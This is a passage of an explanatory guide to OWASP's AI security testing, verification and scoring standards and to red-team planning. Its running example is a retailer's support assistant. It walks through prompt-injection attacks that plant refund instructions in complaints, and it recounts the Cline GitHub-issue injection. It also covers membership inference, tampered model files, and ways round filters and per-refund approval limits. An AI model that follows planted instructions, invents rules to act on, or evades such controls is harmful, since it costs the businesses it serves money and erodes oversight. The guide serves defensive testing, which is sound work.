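| Model (MOD, 7) | Evasion attacks; runtime model poisoning; poisoned training sets; membership inference; inversion attacks; robustness to new data; goal alignment |
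| Infrastructure (INF, 6) | Supply-chain tampering; resource exhaustion; plugin boundary violations; capability misuse; fine-tuning poisoning; development-time model theft |
| Data (DAT, 5) | Training data exposure; runtime exfiltration; dataset diversity and coverage; harmful content in data; data minimisation and consent |

Some application tests examine different sides of the same attack. In the test for sensitive data leaks, the tester tries to get private information out of the assistant, while in the input leakage test, the tester tracks where customers' input goes. For the input leakage test, mastepanoski suggests submitting sensitive text in one session and looking for it in other sessions, caches and logs. The retailer could pass the first test and fail the second if it stored every conversation in a log that all its employees could read.

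The model tests include attacks on classifiers and on the privacy of training data. In an inversion attack, for example, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct some of its training data, such as a face or a personal record. Infrastructure tests cover the components and permissions around the model, and data tests cover what the training data contain and whether private data can leak.

A test's group is a poor indication of who should run it. Poisoning appears in the titles of two model tests and one infrastructure test but in none of the data tests. The forged policy page from the retailer's document store belongs in the application group, under embedding manipulation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, which the search index uses to find passages relevant to a question. A company that asked one contractor to run just the data tests would miss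 most of the ways someone could tamper with its data.

Version 1 of the guide came out shortly before OWASP's list for agents and covers agents in less detail than that list. It has tests for an agent's limits, plugin boundaries and misuse of capabilities, but none specifically for forged messages between agents or cascading failures. It also refers to the 2025 edition of the LLM list. Eight codes on that list changed meaning in 2026, so a tester using the guide with the 2026 list should match risks by name, not by code.

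### Testing for a planted instruction

AITG-APP-02 tests whether malicious content from outside can manipulate the system. In mastepanoski's version, the tester hides instructions in content the system reads, such as documents, web pages and emails, and in less visible places such as metadata and image descriptions. More elaborate attempts spread the attack over several steps.

The retailer should run this test on a copy of the assistant that has the live model version, system prompt and permissions, but whose refund tool logs refunds without paying them. The testers file a complaint from one customer account and include an instruction to refund an ineligible order. They then ask an ordinary question from another account about a product in the complaint, so that the assistant's search is likely to retrieve the complaint. As a control, they repeat the procedure with the same complaint without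 the instruction. If the assistant still refunds the order, the cause is its handling of returns and not prompt injection.

The attack can stop at several points, so testers learn more by recording how far each run went. In this invented example, they made 200 runs.

| Point reached | Runs | Share of the runs that reached the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks the question | 200 | |
| Search retrieves the planted complaint | 80 | 40% |
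| Model requests the refund | 16 | 20% |
| Refund tool pays | 4 | 25% |

The attack success rate is 2 per cent if the attacker's goal is a payment and 8 per cent if it is a request to the refund tool, so a report has to state the goal. By mastepanoski's indicators, the assistant failed in all 16 runs in which the model followed an instruction from external content, whether or not any money left the account. The model followed the instruction in 20 per cent of the runs in which it received it. This figure may be the most useful for planning, because an attacker could make the search retrieve the complaint more often by mentioning more products in it.

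The suggested remedies are to keep external content separate from the system's instructions, clean it before the model reads it, verify where it came from, and limit what the model can do in response to it. Separation and cleaning can only lower the 20 per cent, but a refund tool that checks every order against the returns policy could stop these payments altogether.

A retest after that repair might show the same 16 requests but no payments. The retailer would have fixed the refund tool, but the model would be as easy to manipulate as before. The report should include both results because the next tool the retailer connects may not have such a check.

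### Testing whether a model reveals its training records

AITG-MOD-04 tests whether membership inference works against a model. The retailer would need this test if it had fine-tuned a model on past support cases.

The testers need a set of cases that the model trained on and a set that it did not. They flag a case as training data if the model's error on it falls below a cut-off. mastepanoski also lists a more elaborate method using shadow models, which the testers train to imitate the target. Because the testers know which records went into the shadow models, they can learn how a model's answers differ between familiar and unfamiliar records.

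Suppose the testers have 1,000 training cases and 1,000 outside cases, and with one cut-off they flag 600 of the training cases and 400 of the outside cases. The true positive rate is 60 per cent and the false positive rate is 40 per cent. Random guessing would give two rates that are about equal. Each cut-off gives a pair of rates, and plotting all the pairs gives a curve. The area under this curve is a common measure of how well the attack works. It equals the probability that the model has a lower error on a random training case than on a random outside case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect attack.

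A serious leak is possible even when the area is close to 0.5. With a much stricter cut-off, the testers might flag 80 training cases and only 10 others, so 89 per cent of the flagged cases would be in the training data. The attack may be almost useless against everybody else, but it exposes those 80 customers with some confidence. Testers should therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. In this example, the true positive rate is 8 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

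What an attacker learns also depends on what share of the people they ask about are in the training data. In the example, half the cases were training data. If only one in ten were, the same strict cut-off would flag 80 of 1,000 training cases and 90 of 9,000 others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong even with the same model and attack.

The test is easy to get wrong, because the two sets of cases must differ only in whether they were used for training. If the training cases date from 2024 and the outside cases from 2025, the test may detect new product names and falsely indicate a leak. The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* includes research that recommends ways to avoid such mistakes with large language models. The recommendations include splitting the data at random, inserting unique random sequences into the training data, and correcting for differences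 afterwards. The retailer could set aside a random tenth of its support cases before fine-tuning. Otherwise, it would have to look for comparable cases later and could not be sure that they were comparable.

One remedy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the model. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Other remedies are removing sensitive records, training in ways that reduce memorisation, and hiding the model's confidence scores from users. Hiding the scores is easy, but it doesn't change what the model has memorised, and an attacker may find another way to estimate the model's error. A support assistant has little need to learn customers' names, so the retailer would do better to delete personal details from the cases before fine-tuning. The testers have to repeat their measurements after any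 retraining.

### Testing whether someone has altered a component

AITG-INF-01 checks whether models, libraries, plugins or datasets contain known vulnerabilities or have been tampered with. It requires much less interpretation than the other two tests. The tester makes an inventory of components, checks file integrity, scans the files for malicious code and compares library versions with lists of known flaws.

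The usual integrity check uses a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If the retailer's copy of the file produces a different checksum from the one the publisher announced, the copy is not what the publisher released. Scanning for code is necessary because some common model formats can run commands as soon as a program loads the file. Without a scan, the retailer might infect its own server by opening a downloaded fraud classifier to test it.

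These checks show whether the current files are sound, but not whether the retailer would notice a bad one. To find that out, the testers could change a single byte in a copy of the classifier and try to install it in a test environment. If the installation succeeds, the retailer has no working integrity check.

A signature also shows who vouches for a file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that a model's producer make signed claims about it, for example about how it was made. The user first decides whether to trust the producer and then verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that this producer made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may be false. If the user learns that it is, they can reduce their trust in that producer. A producer might also unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and the file would pass every integrity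 check. The guide's test for poisoned training sets is meant to find this problem, partly by comparing the model's behaviour with that of a clean one.

If a checksum does not match, the retailer should stop using the component and find out how it changed before installing another copy. If a check was missing, the retailer should make its installation process reject files with the wrong checksum or without a signature from a trusted producer. Google also recommends conventional measures, such as protecting the supply chain of ordinary software and restricting access to the machines that store and run models.

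### Is the goal security or trustworthiness?

OWASP presents the guide as a standard for testing trustworthiness, on the principle that "Security is not sufficient, AI Trustworthiness is the real objective." Eight of the 32 tests therefore look for problems that can occur without an attacker: content bias, hallucinations, over-reliance, explainability, robustness to new data, goal alignment, dataset diversity, and data minimisation and consent. The tests for toxic output and harmful content in data could be added to this list or counted as security tests. For instance, mastepanoski's version of the toxic output test consists mostly of attempts to defeat content filters, which makes it a test for jailbreaks.

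OWASP justifies this breadth by arguing that AI systems fail in many ways that conventional security testing does not cover, including bias, invented facts and a gradual decline in performance as the world changes. Once the retailer's testers have built a copy of the assistant with a harmless refund tool and full logs, they can use it to look for refunds that the assistant grants under returns rules it made up, as well as refunds that an attacker obtains.

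Some of the broader tests also help with security. For the explainability test, mastepanoski asks whether an audit trail exists for the system's decisions. If the assistant's log shows which passages the model read before each refund, an investigator can trace a suspicious payment to a planted complaint. Without that log, the retailer might assume the model had simply made a mistake. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, so the test also checks whether explanations match what the system does.

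The objection is that "trustworthiness" groups very different findings together. A security finding describes something an attacker can do, and one reliable demonstration may be enough to justify an urgent repair. A bias finding usually describes a difference between groups of customers, which takes a large sample to establish. If the assistant grants 90 per cent of valid refund requests from one group and 88 per cent from another, testers would need about 3,800 conversations per group by the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). Few penetration testers plan for work on that scale or have the training to design it.

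A combined score would make matters worse. If the retailer's managers were told that the assistant had passed 28 of 32 tests, they could not tell whether the four failures were incomplete disclaimers or open routes to the refund tool. They might also send the findings to the wrong people. Engineers can restrict a tool's permissions, but lawyers and managers need to help decide which differences between customers are unfair.

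OWASP's projects differ on the scope of testing. *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project on AI threats and controls, notes that red teaming can extend beyond security but focuses on security. A short OWASP description of the AI Testing Guide on Morana's website also refers to managing security risks and does not mention trustworthiness.

The objection is about how testers report results, not whether to run the eight tests. The retailer can run both kinds of test and list the findings separately, noting whether each one requires an attacker. An invented returns rule would then be listed as a quality failure with a financial cost. If customers could reliably trigger it by wording their questions in a certain way, the retailer would move it to the security list.

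### Numbers, judgement and access

Some tests have a clear answer, such as whether a checksum matches or whether a plugin can read a file outside its permitted area. Others produce a number, such as the attack success rate for prompt injection, the share of false statements for hallucinations or the area under the curve for membership inference, and the team needs a limit to compare it with. In mastepanoski's version, the signs of failure for the application and model tests are described only in words, such as a "significant performance drop" on unfamiliar data, so two teams could measure the same drop of 6 percentage points and reach opposite verdicts. A team should set its limits before it sees the results. For membership inference, a natural starting point is an area under the curve of 0.5, which always means chance.

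The tests for over-reliance, explainability and goal alignment depend most on judgement. To test for over-reliance, for example, the tester examines whether the design encourages users to trust answers without checking them. A disclaimer at the foot of the page may satisfy one assessor and not another, so it helps to have two people assess the design independently and report where they differ. Condensed versions of the guide can add confusion. In mastepanoski's version, the indicators for most tests describe failures, but those for explainability describe success, so an AI agent that followed the list mechanically could report a good result as a fault.

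Many companies rent their language model and cannot run every test on it. The rough breakdown below of the 32 tests leaves aside the fraud classifier and assumes that the retailer's assistant uses a rented model without fine-tuning.

| What the retailer can do | Tests |
|---|---|
| Run the test on its own application (18) | APP-01 to 03, APP-05 to 08, APP-10 to 14, MOD-06 and 07, INF-02 to 04, DAT-02 |
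| Run part of the test (8) | APP-04, APP-09, MOD-01, MOD-05, INF-01, DAT-01, DAT-04, DAT-05 |
| Rely on the supplier (6) | MOD-02 to 04, INF-05, INF-06, DAT-03 |

For tests in the second row, the retailer can usually examine its own side of the system. It can search for customers' messages in its own logs but not in the supplier's, and it can verify its own software libraries but not the file that contains the model's weights. It can try evasion and inversion attacks by sending inputs and reading outputs, but the stronger versions require access to the model's internal calculations. Even some tests in the first row may need the supplier's consent. A test for resource exhaustion, for example, deliberately sends the supplier's machines requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

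The six tests in the last row depend on training data, training processes or development systems that only the supplier controls. Membership inference is the clearest case, because the retailer cannot form the two sets that the test compares without a list of the records in the training data. The retailer can ask the supplier for test results and the test conditions. If the supplier refuses, the retailer's report should mark these tests as not done rather than passed.

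## When does a system pass, and how serious is a failure?

After using the AI Testing Guide to look for weaknesses, a retailer still has to decide whether its assistant is protected well enough to go live and which weakness to fix first. OWASP has a separate project for each decision. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists protections that an assessor can check, and the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores the severity of a weakness from 0 to 10.

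### A standard made of checkable statements

OWASP modelled AISVS on its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for ordinary web applications. Version 1.0 of AISVS has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. It came out in 2026, after 1 April, when a blog review, *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), still discussed a draft. Some chapters cover stages in a model's life, from training data and supply chain to monitoring, and others cover parts of an application, such as inputs, document search, agents and MCP connections.

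Every requirement begins with the words "Verify that". OWASP's *序文*, the preface to a pre-release version, says an assessor must be able to confirm each one objectively by testing, inspection or audit. A statement such as "the assistant should handle refunds responsibly" would not qualify, because two assessors could disagree about whether a system met it.

Each requirement belongs to one of the standard's three levels.

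| Level | Controls | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | Every AI application, including internal tools |
| 2 | Standard | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries, high-value targets |

The retailer's assistant talks to customers and reads their orders, so it belongs at Level 2. OWASP recommends at least that level for most systems in production.

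OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework, so it does not settle who in the company answers for the assistant. It is also not a risk management method or a list of recommended products. The pre-release preface excludes general application security, such as protection against SQL injection, so a retailer could meet every AISVS requirement and still lose its order database through a badly written web form. OWASP advises organisations there to apply ASVS alongside AISVS.

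In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, argues that the narrow scope is useful. He points out that a board can approve an AI policy and a purchasing team can collect suppliers' promises without anyone learning whether the controls work. LRQA sells security testing, so it gains if companies agree, but the point is sound. A policy that limits what the assistant may refund has no effect until somebody builds the limit into the refund tool.

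Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) recommends also using the standard during design, before there is anything to test, as development teams already do with ASVS. It takes much less work to decide at that stage that the refund tool will check who owns an order than to add the check after a red team has obtained a refund on someone else's order.

Assessors should cite requirements with the version number, because requirement numbers may change between versions. For example, "v1.0-C9.4.3" means chapter 9, section 4, requirement 3 of version 1.0. OWASP has locked the text of that version and is working on 1.01. The pre-release preface gave the number of chapters as 14, but version 1.0 has 12, so a checklist copied from a draft may point to the wrong requirements.

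### Checking three requirements

An assessor who has only the wording of a requirement must still work out what evidence would show whether a system meets it. For each of the 191 requirements in the standard, OWASP's research wiki describes the attacks that the control is meant to stop, the audit steps and evidence to collect, and the known gaps. The notes on gaps rate the maturity of the available tools and record open research questions. They matter most for controls that depend on recognising an attack, because an assessor might otherwise assume that an installed product works as advertised.

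In the draft that *The First Real Standard for AI Security* discusses, the input validation chapter has a Level 1 requirement, 2.1.1, to screen inputs for prompt injection. For the retailer, the assessor would start from the map of the system and list every route by which outside text reaches the model: the chat window, complaints, product reviews and order notes. The evidence would include the filter's settings, version and logs. The assessor could then test each route by sending a harmless phrase that the filter is known to block and seeing whether it reaches the model. Complaints that entered the document store before the retailer installed the filter need a separate check, as does the assistant's behaviour when the filter crashes. If the assistant carries on without screening, an attacker may only need to overload the filter.

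Customers may also attach photographs of damaged goods. At Level 2, the draft chapter requires the system to check images and audio for known attack patterns, and to block the input or reduce what the model can do if it finds one.

For agents, version 1.0 includes C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credential here is the secret key the assistant uses to prove to the refund tool that a request comes from it. OWASP's *付録 D*, a pre-release appendix that indexes the controls, lists a related requirement that each agent have its own cryptographic identity. An assessor would ask for the written schedule and compare it with the creation dates of the last few keys. The assessor should also try an old key on the refund tool in a test environment, because a company can issue new keys every month and forget to cancel the old ones.

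A case from February 2026 shows why an agent's credentials are worth protecting. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* recounts how the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated a route to the production releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. He injected an instruction into the title of a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or request. Cline's agent read the title and installed a malicious package, which contaminated a cache shared by the build system. An attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing the software. Regular rotation would limit how long stolen credentials stay useful, but it would not stop an attacker who used them the same afternoon.

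The chapter on adversarial robustness covers evasion, extraction, membership inference and similar attacks, as well as jailbreaks. OWASP's *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, the pre-release text of that chapter, opens with a Level 1 requirement that "refusal and safe-completion guardrails are enforced" against categories of content the model must not produce. The assessor would need the retailer's list of those categories, which might include instructions for disabling a power tool's safety guard. The assessor would also need the guardrail's settings in the live system and a record of how the assistant answered sample requests in every category.

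Assessors could disagree about what "enforced" means. One might be satisfied that the guardrail is switched on and refuses plain requests, while another might spend two days trying to get round it. The next requirement in the draft requires the developer to keep a suite of jailbreak attempts and other test prompts under version control. That makes the testing easier to repeat, but the suite can still consist of attacks that every modern model refuses.

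### Meeting a requirement and resisting an attack

Suppose the retailer's prompt-injection filter passes its assessment. Every route goes through it, the logs are complete, and it blocks all 50 known injections that the assessor sends. A red team then rewrites the planted complaint so that the instruction looks like a note from the returns department. The filter lets it through and the assistant pays. The pass was still correct, because the requirement was to screen inputs and the system does so. A system can therefore have the required control and still be open to attack. This is a particular problem for prompt injection, because a filter built on another model has much the same difficulty as the assistant in telling an attacker's instructions from ordinary text.

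Even a control in ordinary code can work as designed and still be bypassed. According to Beard, the chapter on agents requires human approval for high-impact actions. The retailer might define these as refunds above £50, and an assessor could confirm with a few direct calls that the tool never pays £51 without an employee's approval. An attacker could still obtain £450 by asking for ten refunds of £45, because the rule applies to each refund and not to the total. A monthly limit on what the tool can pay each customer would prevent this, and an assessor could verify that limit just as easily.

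Defenders of verification reply that control audits, unlike attacks, are repeatable. Two competent assessors who read the same settings should reach the same verdict, and the retailer can use software to repeat many of the checks whenever it changes the assistant. It can also write a requirement into a supplier's contract. Attack results depend on the red team's skill and time and on the model's randomness, so a retailer that relied on red teams alone might pass in March and fail in April without having changed anything.

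This is a good argument for auditing controls, but passing an audit does not in itself show that a system resists attack. How much an audit can show depends on the control. If the refund tool's code rejects any order that does not belong to the logged-in customer, the wording of the attack makes no difference. An assessor who has checked the code and tried to call the tool with other people's order numbers has good reason to think that refunds on those orders will fail. A filter or a trained refusal works only some of the time, and inspecting its settings reveals very little about how often. The retailer should therefore audit both kinds of control and attack the filter as well. AISVS allows this, since testing is one of its three ways to confirm a requirement and OWASP suggests using the standard in penetration tests.

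LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, lists controls and evaluations separately in its framework. One control is to test guardrails regularly by trying to bypass them. In one evaluation, an automated adversary tries over many turns to push an application outside its intended use, and a judge then decides whether the adversary succeeded. An organisation can have the testing control in place and still get a bad result from the evaluation, so its managers need to hear about both.

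### Why ordinary severity scores fit agents poorly

AISVS assigns each requirement a level but does not rate the severity of failing to meet it. If the retailer's keys never expire and its filter does not cover complaints, AISVS does not rank the two problems. Security teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the organisation FIRST publishes. An assessor rates how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether another person has to do anything, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A calculator turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10.

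OWASP objects that a CVSS score depends too little on what the surrounding system can do. It gives the example of a SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0, which it considers dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a flaw may have an effect only some of the time, which CVSS was not designed to account for. Lakera, which sells AI security products, adds in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* that CVSS handles chains of weaknesses poorly and that different analysts often give the same flaw different scores.

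The complaint about surrounding systems is weaker than it used to be. CVSS 4.0, which AIVSS builds on, has separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to connected systems, so an assessor can record that a hijacked assistant sends false instructions to the payment system. CVSS still has no way to distinguish an agent that acts alone from one that waits for an employee, except through whatever the assessor can fit into those ratings.

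### Scoring the planted complaint

OWASP presented AIVSS as a draft in November 2025, with version 1.0 expected in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). The project's website has version 0.8, which Ken Huang announced on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The formula below comes from that version and could change.

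AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total cannot exceed 10. Each of the ten factors scores 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if the characteristic is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because turning a demonstrated plain-language attack into a real one takes hardly any work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

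Suppose a customer can plant an instruction in a complaint, and the refund tool pays up to £50 without approval or checking whether the order is eligible. The attack is easy to carry out over the internet. It requires only a customer account and another customer who unknowingly triggers it by asking a question. The harm to the integrity of the assistant and the payment system is low because each payment is small. Nothing leaks or stops working. If the assessor also decides that the attack needs no special conditions, the CVSS 4.0 score is 5.1, which is medium.

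The assessor then scores the assistant on the ten factors.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It pays small refunds in the live system without an employee |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can change records, but only through a narrow refund tool |
| Natural-language control | 1.0 | What it reads can lead directly to a refund |
| Use of context | 0.5 | It acts on orders and retrieved passages, not on wider surroundings |
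| Non-determinism | 1.0 | Its behaviour varies and nothing checks eligibility afterwards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show what it read and did, but not why |
| Persistence | 1.0 | The complaint stays in the document store across sessions |
| Changing identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Other agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It cannot change its prompt, tools or code |

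The factors add up to 5.5. The testers have demonstrated the attack on a copy of the assistant, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is (10 − 5.1) × 0.55 × 0.97, or 2.61, which brings the total to 7.71. The retailer has no effective defence, so the mitigation factor is 1.00 and the AIVSS score is 7.7. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, in which 7.0 to 8.9 is high, so the flaw moves from medium to high.

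Suppose the retailer installs the filter that passed its AISVS assessment. OWASP treats a defence as partial if nobody has validated it against realistic attacks, so an audit of the filter's settings justifies a factor no lower than 0.83, which reduces the score to 6.4. To get the full reduction, the retailer must show that a defence is effective and that the system enforces it consistently. The score would fall to 5.2 if the refund tool checked every order against the returns policy and testers had tried and failed to bypass that check.

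That final figure looks harsh for a flaw that can no longer cost the retailer anything in this way. OWASP does not let the mitigation factor fall below 0.67 because it believes no defence can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour. The project's designers agreed on this minimum, which OWASP calls provisional and plans to adjust as organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, the retailer could sensibly reassess the CVSS part, since the repair has changed the impact on payments, and record that the model still follows planted instructions.

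### How much of the score is judgement?

Several factors are mostly factual. An assessor can check the configuration to see whether the assistant has a fixed account, works with other agents or can change its own tools. The scores for context, non-determinism and opacity depend much more on opinion, because the scoring guide separates the grades with words such as "narrow", "strict" and "weak". Scoring autonomy also takes judgement, such as deciding whether a £50 refund counts as a critical action.

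OWASP's worked example of a poisoned document store shows how easily assessors could reach different scores. An employee tampers with the database behind a company's public-relations agent, which then leaks internal information. OWASP scores the agent 1.0 for self-modification, reasoning that it modifies its own context when it retrieves documents. But the scoring guide reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and retrieval does none of these. OWASP also gives the agent full marks for context and opacity. If the retailer's assessor copied those three scores, the factors would add up to 7.5 and the planted complaint would score 8.7 instead of 7.7.

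These disagreements may matter less than they seem to. With a CVSS score of 5.1, changing any one factor by half a point moves the result by only about 0.24. A lenient assessor who gave autonomy and non-determinism 0.5 each would reach 7.2, so the flaw is high severity on all three readings. OWASP tells users to go by the severity band and ignore decimal differences within it. It also tells them not to average scores across findings, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same difference in severity as the gap between 9 and 10.

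Choices outside the ten factors can move the flaw to another band. Calling the defences partial instead of weak lowers its score from 7.7 to 6.4. Changing a single CVSS rating can also move it to another band. The attack works only if the search retrieves the complaint, and an assessor might well count that as a special condition. The CVSS score would then fall to about 2 and the AIVSS score to a little over 6, which is medium. The retailer should therefore keep the inputs with the score. OWASP makes recording them optional, but without them nobody can tell whether two scores differ because the flaws differ or because the assessors made different choices.

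The formula also counts some dangers twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises both the CVSS score and the factors for tools and other agents. The formula gives all ten factors equal weight, although an agent that rewrites its own code is presumably more worrying than one that takes instructions in English. It also leaves out the attack success rate. If the ratings are otherwise the same, a planted complaint that works once in 50 attempts gets the same score as one that works nearly every time, even though the retailer would surely fix the weakness behind the reliable one sooner.

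High scores also bunch together. The first six worked examples in OWASP's document have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0. A security team with six such findings would know that they are all urgent but have little guidance on which to fix first. OWASP is working with partners on a companion method that would use decision trees to turn a severity band into a recommended action for a particular organisation.

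AIVSS is more useful for comparing flaws across systems than for ranking flaws within one. If an assessor gives one assistant the same factor scores, threat multiplier and mitigation factor for two flaws, the formula raises both scores and leaves the flaws in their CVSS order. But a flaw in the refund assistant can score higher than a technically worse flaw in a search tool that only displays documents. OWASP's formula needs only a CVSS score, which a retailer's assessor can calculate for a system the retailer built for its own use. Most flaws in such a system would have no published entry in the CVE list, the public register of known software flaws. Spektion, a security vendor, describes AIVSS as dependent on a CVE entry, but OWASP's own examples are invented scenarios without one.

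OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent before repairing the underlying flaw when the uplift is larger than the CVSS score. This would apply to the planted complaint if the assessor had chosen the lower CVSS rating, because the uplift would be more than 4 on a base of about 2. The retailer could require approval for every refund, narrow the tool's permissions or remove complaints from the document store. Such changes have a limited effect on the score. Requiring approval for every refund, for example, reduces the autonomy factor from 1.0 to 0 but lowers the original score only from 7.7 to 7.2. An assessor could also count the approval step as a mitigation and lower the score again. Version 0.8 does not clearly separate a restriction on the agent from a defence against the flaw, so two assessors could give the same repaired assistant quite different scores.

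## How is a red-team exercise planned and run?

Besides listing test cases, the planners of a red-team exercise must decide which harm to aim for, what the testers may access, how much they know at the start, when they must stop and who receives the results. Three publications help with these decisions. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the whole exercise. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, concentrates on agents. The testing chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange gives step-by-step procedures for particular attacks.

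### Objectives, scope and access

OWASP advises teams to start with applications that trigger business actions or handle sensitive data. Customer-facing chatbots come before ordinary text classifiers, so the retailer's assistant would be near the top of the list. The type of system is only a rough guide, though, because a great deal of money depends on the retailer's fraud classifier.

The objective should state what an attacker would achieve, such as a refund on an ineligible order. If the retailer asks its team only to "test the assistant for prompt injection", the testers have no particular reason to examine the refund tool and no clear way to tell when they have succeeded. The scope lists the systems the team will test, the kinds of test it will use and what is off limits. The retailer might include the assistant, the document store and the refund tool, and exclude the payment company,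 the model supplier's servers and real customers' accounts.

In a black-box test, testers have only the access a customer has. OWASP warns that this approach doesn't suit every application. When a model is deeply embedded in a business process, testers may learn more if they have partial inside knowledge or assume a breach, which means starting as if an attacker had already passed the first defence. The retailer could plant a complaint directly in the document store, so that the team spends its week testing what happens next. It would then need a separate test to find out how hard it is to get a complaint in.

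OWASP recommends a team that combines AI engineers and security specialists with people who understand ethics, law and the business. The retailer would need somebody from the returns department, because a security tester may not recognise an unjustified refund. In a red-team exercise that OWASP describes, testers asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot in both Japanese and English about legal alcohol limits for drivers. The chatbot answered the English question with the law of English-speaking countries. A team that worked in only one language would have missed this mistake.

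### From the model to the people around it

OWASP divides the exercise into four phases, each with its own checklist. The first is model evaluation, in which the team tests the model by itself for bias, harmful output, weak resistance to jailbreaks and leaks of training data. The team also checks where the model came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it. A retailer that rents its model can do only part of this. OWASP recommends turning attacks that work on the model into test cases for the whole system, because results for the model alone do not carry over to the system.

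The second phase, implementation evaluation, covers the protections and data sources immediately around the model, such as the system prompt, filters, document search and limits on tools. The retailer's testers might try the filter in several languages or plant passages in the document store. Some of these tests do not need the model. To check an output filter, for example, OWASP suggests writing the forbidden answers by hand, which can be quicker than getting a model to produce them. The retailer could run a hundred of these answers through its filter in a few minutes.

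The third phase, system evaluation, extends to servers, software libraries, the deployment process, logs and backups. In one of OWASP's examples, the model's answer contains an image link that leaks private data when the customer's browser loads the image. OWASP recommends both controlling the model's output and cleaning web addresses elsewhere in the system, so the testers should record separately whether the model produces the link and whether the support page loads the image.

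In the last phase, run-time analysis, the team looks at how the system behaves in use, including its effect on people. OWASP's checklist covers hand-offs between AI and employees, excessive trust in the AI's output, and social engineering (manipulating people). Suppose the retailer's employees must approve refunds above £50, and the assistant writes a summary of each case for them. The testers could put 10 unjustified requests into a queue of 100 and count how many of the 10 the employees approve, then give a similar group of employees the same queue without the summaries. If employees approve 6 of the 10 with summaries and 2 without, the summaries may be weakening the approval step, though a result from 10 requests needs repeating.

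A team can spread the phases over a model's life instead of running them one after another. OWASP suggests checking the model's origin when the company acquires it, checking data pipelines during training, and testing for run-time abuse once the model is in service.

The checklists are less helpful for a team that needs instructions. Most entries are short phrases, and OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer that lists techniques without fully explaining how to apply them. Some entries also recur, such as rate limiting, which appears in the implementation, system and run-time lists. A team should assign each check to a named person, because otherwise several people may repeat it or each may assume that someone else has done it.

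### Later OWASP work and hiring a red team

The guide was meant to be the first in a series. It was produced by OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative, which aims to provide a standardised method with benchmarks and tools. OWASP's later work includes a 2026 taxonomy for red teaming and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. A shared taxonomy makes it easier to compare reports from two teams. Vendor criteria are useful to companies like the retailer, which are unlikely to employ their own red team.

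The retailer can also draw on the 2025 guide when it questions a vendor. It should ask who on the vendor's team has attacked AI models and who has tested ordinary applications, since the work needs both skills. It should also ask whether the vendor tests the complete assistant or only sends prompts to the model, how many times the vendor repeats each attack, and whether a person reviews the verdicts of automated tools. OWASP warns that these tools vary widely in how well they judge results. The contract should include a retest after repairs.

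### Twelve threats to agents

OWASP's run-time checklist ends with the twelve headings of a draft guide to red teaming AI agents. The draft began as an internal project at DistributedApps.ai before the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange took it on together. The Alliance released the finished guide in May 2025. The table applies the categories listed by Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, to the retailer's assistant.

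| Category | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Can it use a permission for something other than the approved task? |
| Checker out of the loop | Does an employee receive an alert when refunds exceed a limit? |
| Critical system interaction | Can an unsafe command reach the payment system? |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can an ambiguous request change what it is trying to do? |
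| Hallucination exploitation | Can a customer get it to invent a returns rule and act on it? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | What else could an intruder reach through its account? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Can staff detect a forged policy page and restore the real one? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Does a false claim in one session affect a later one? |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Would a second agent accept a forged message in its name? |
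| Resource and service exhaustion | Can an attacker use up its computing budget? |
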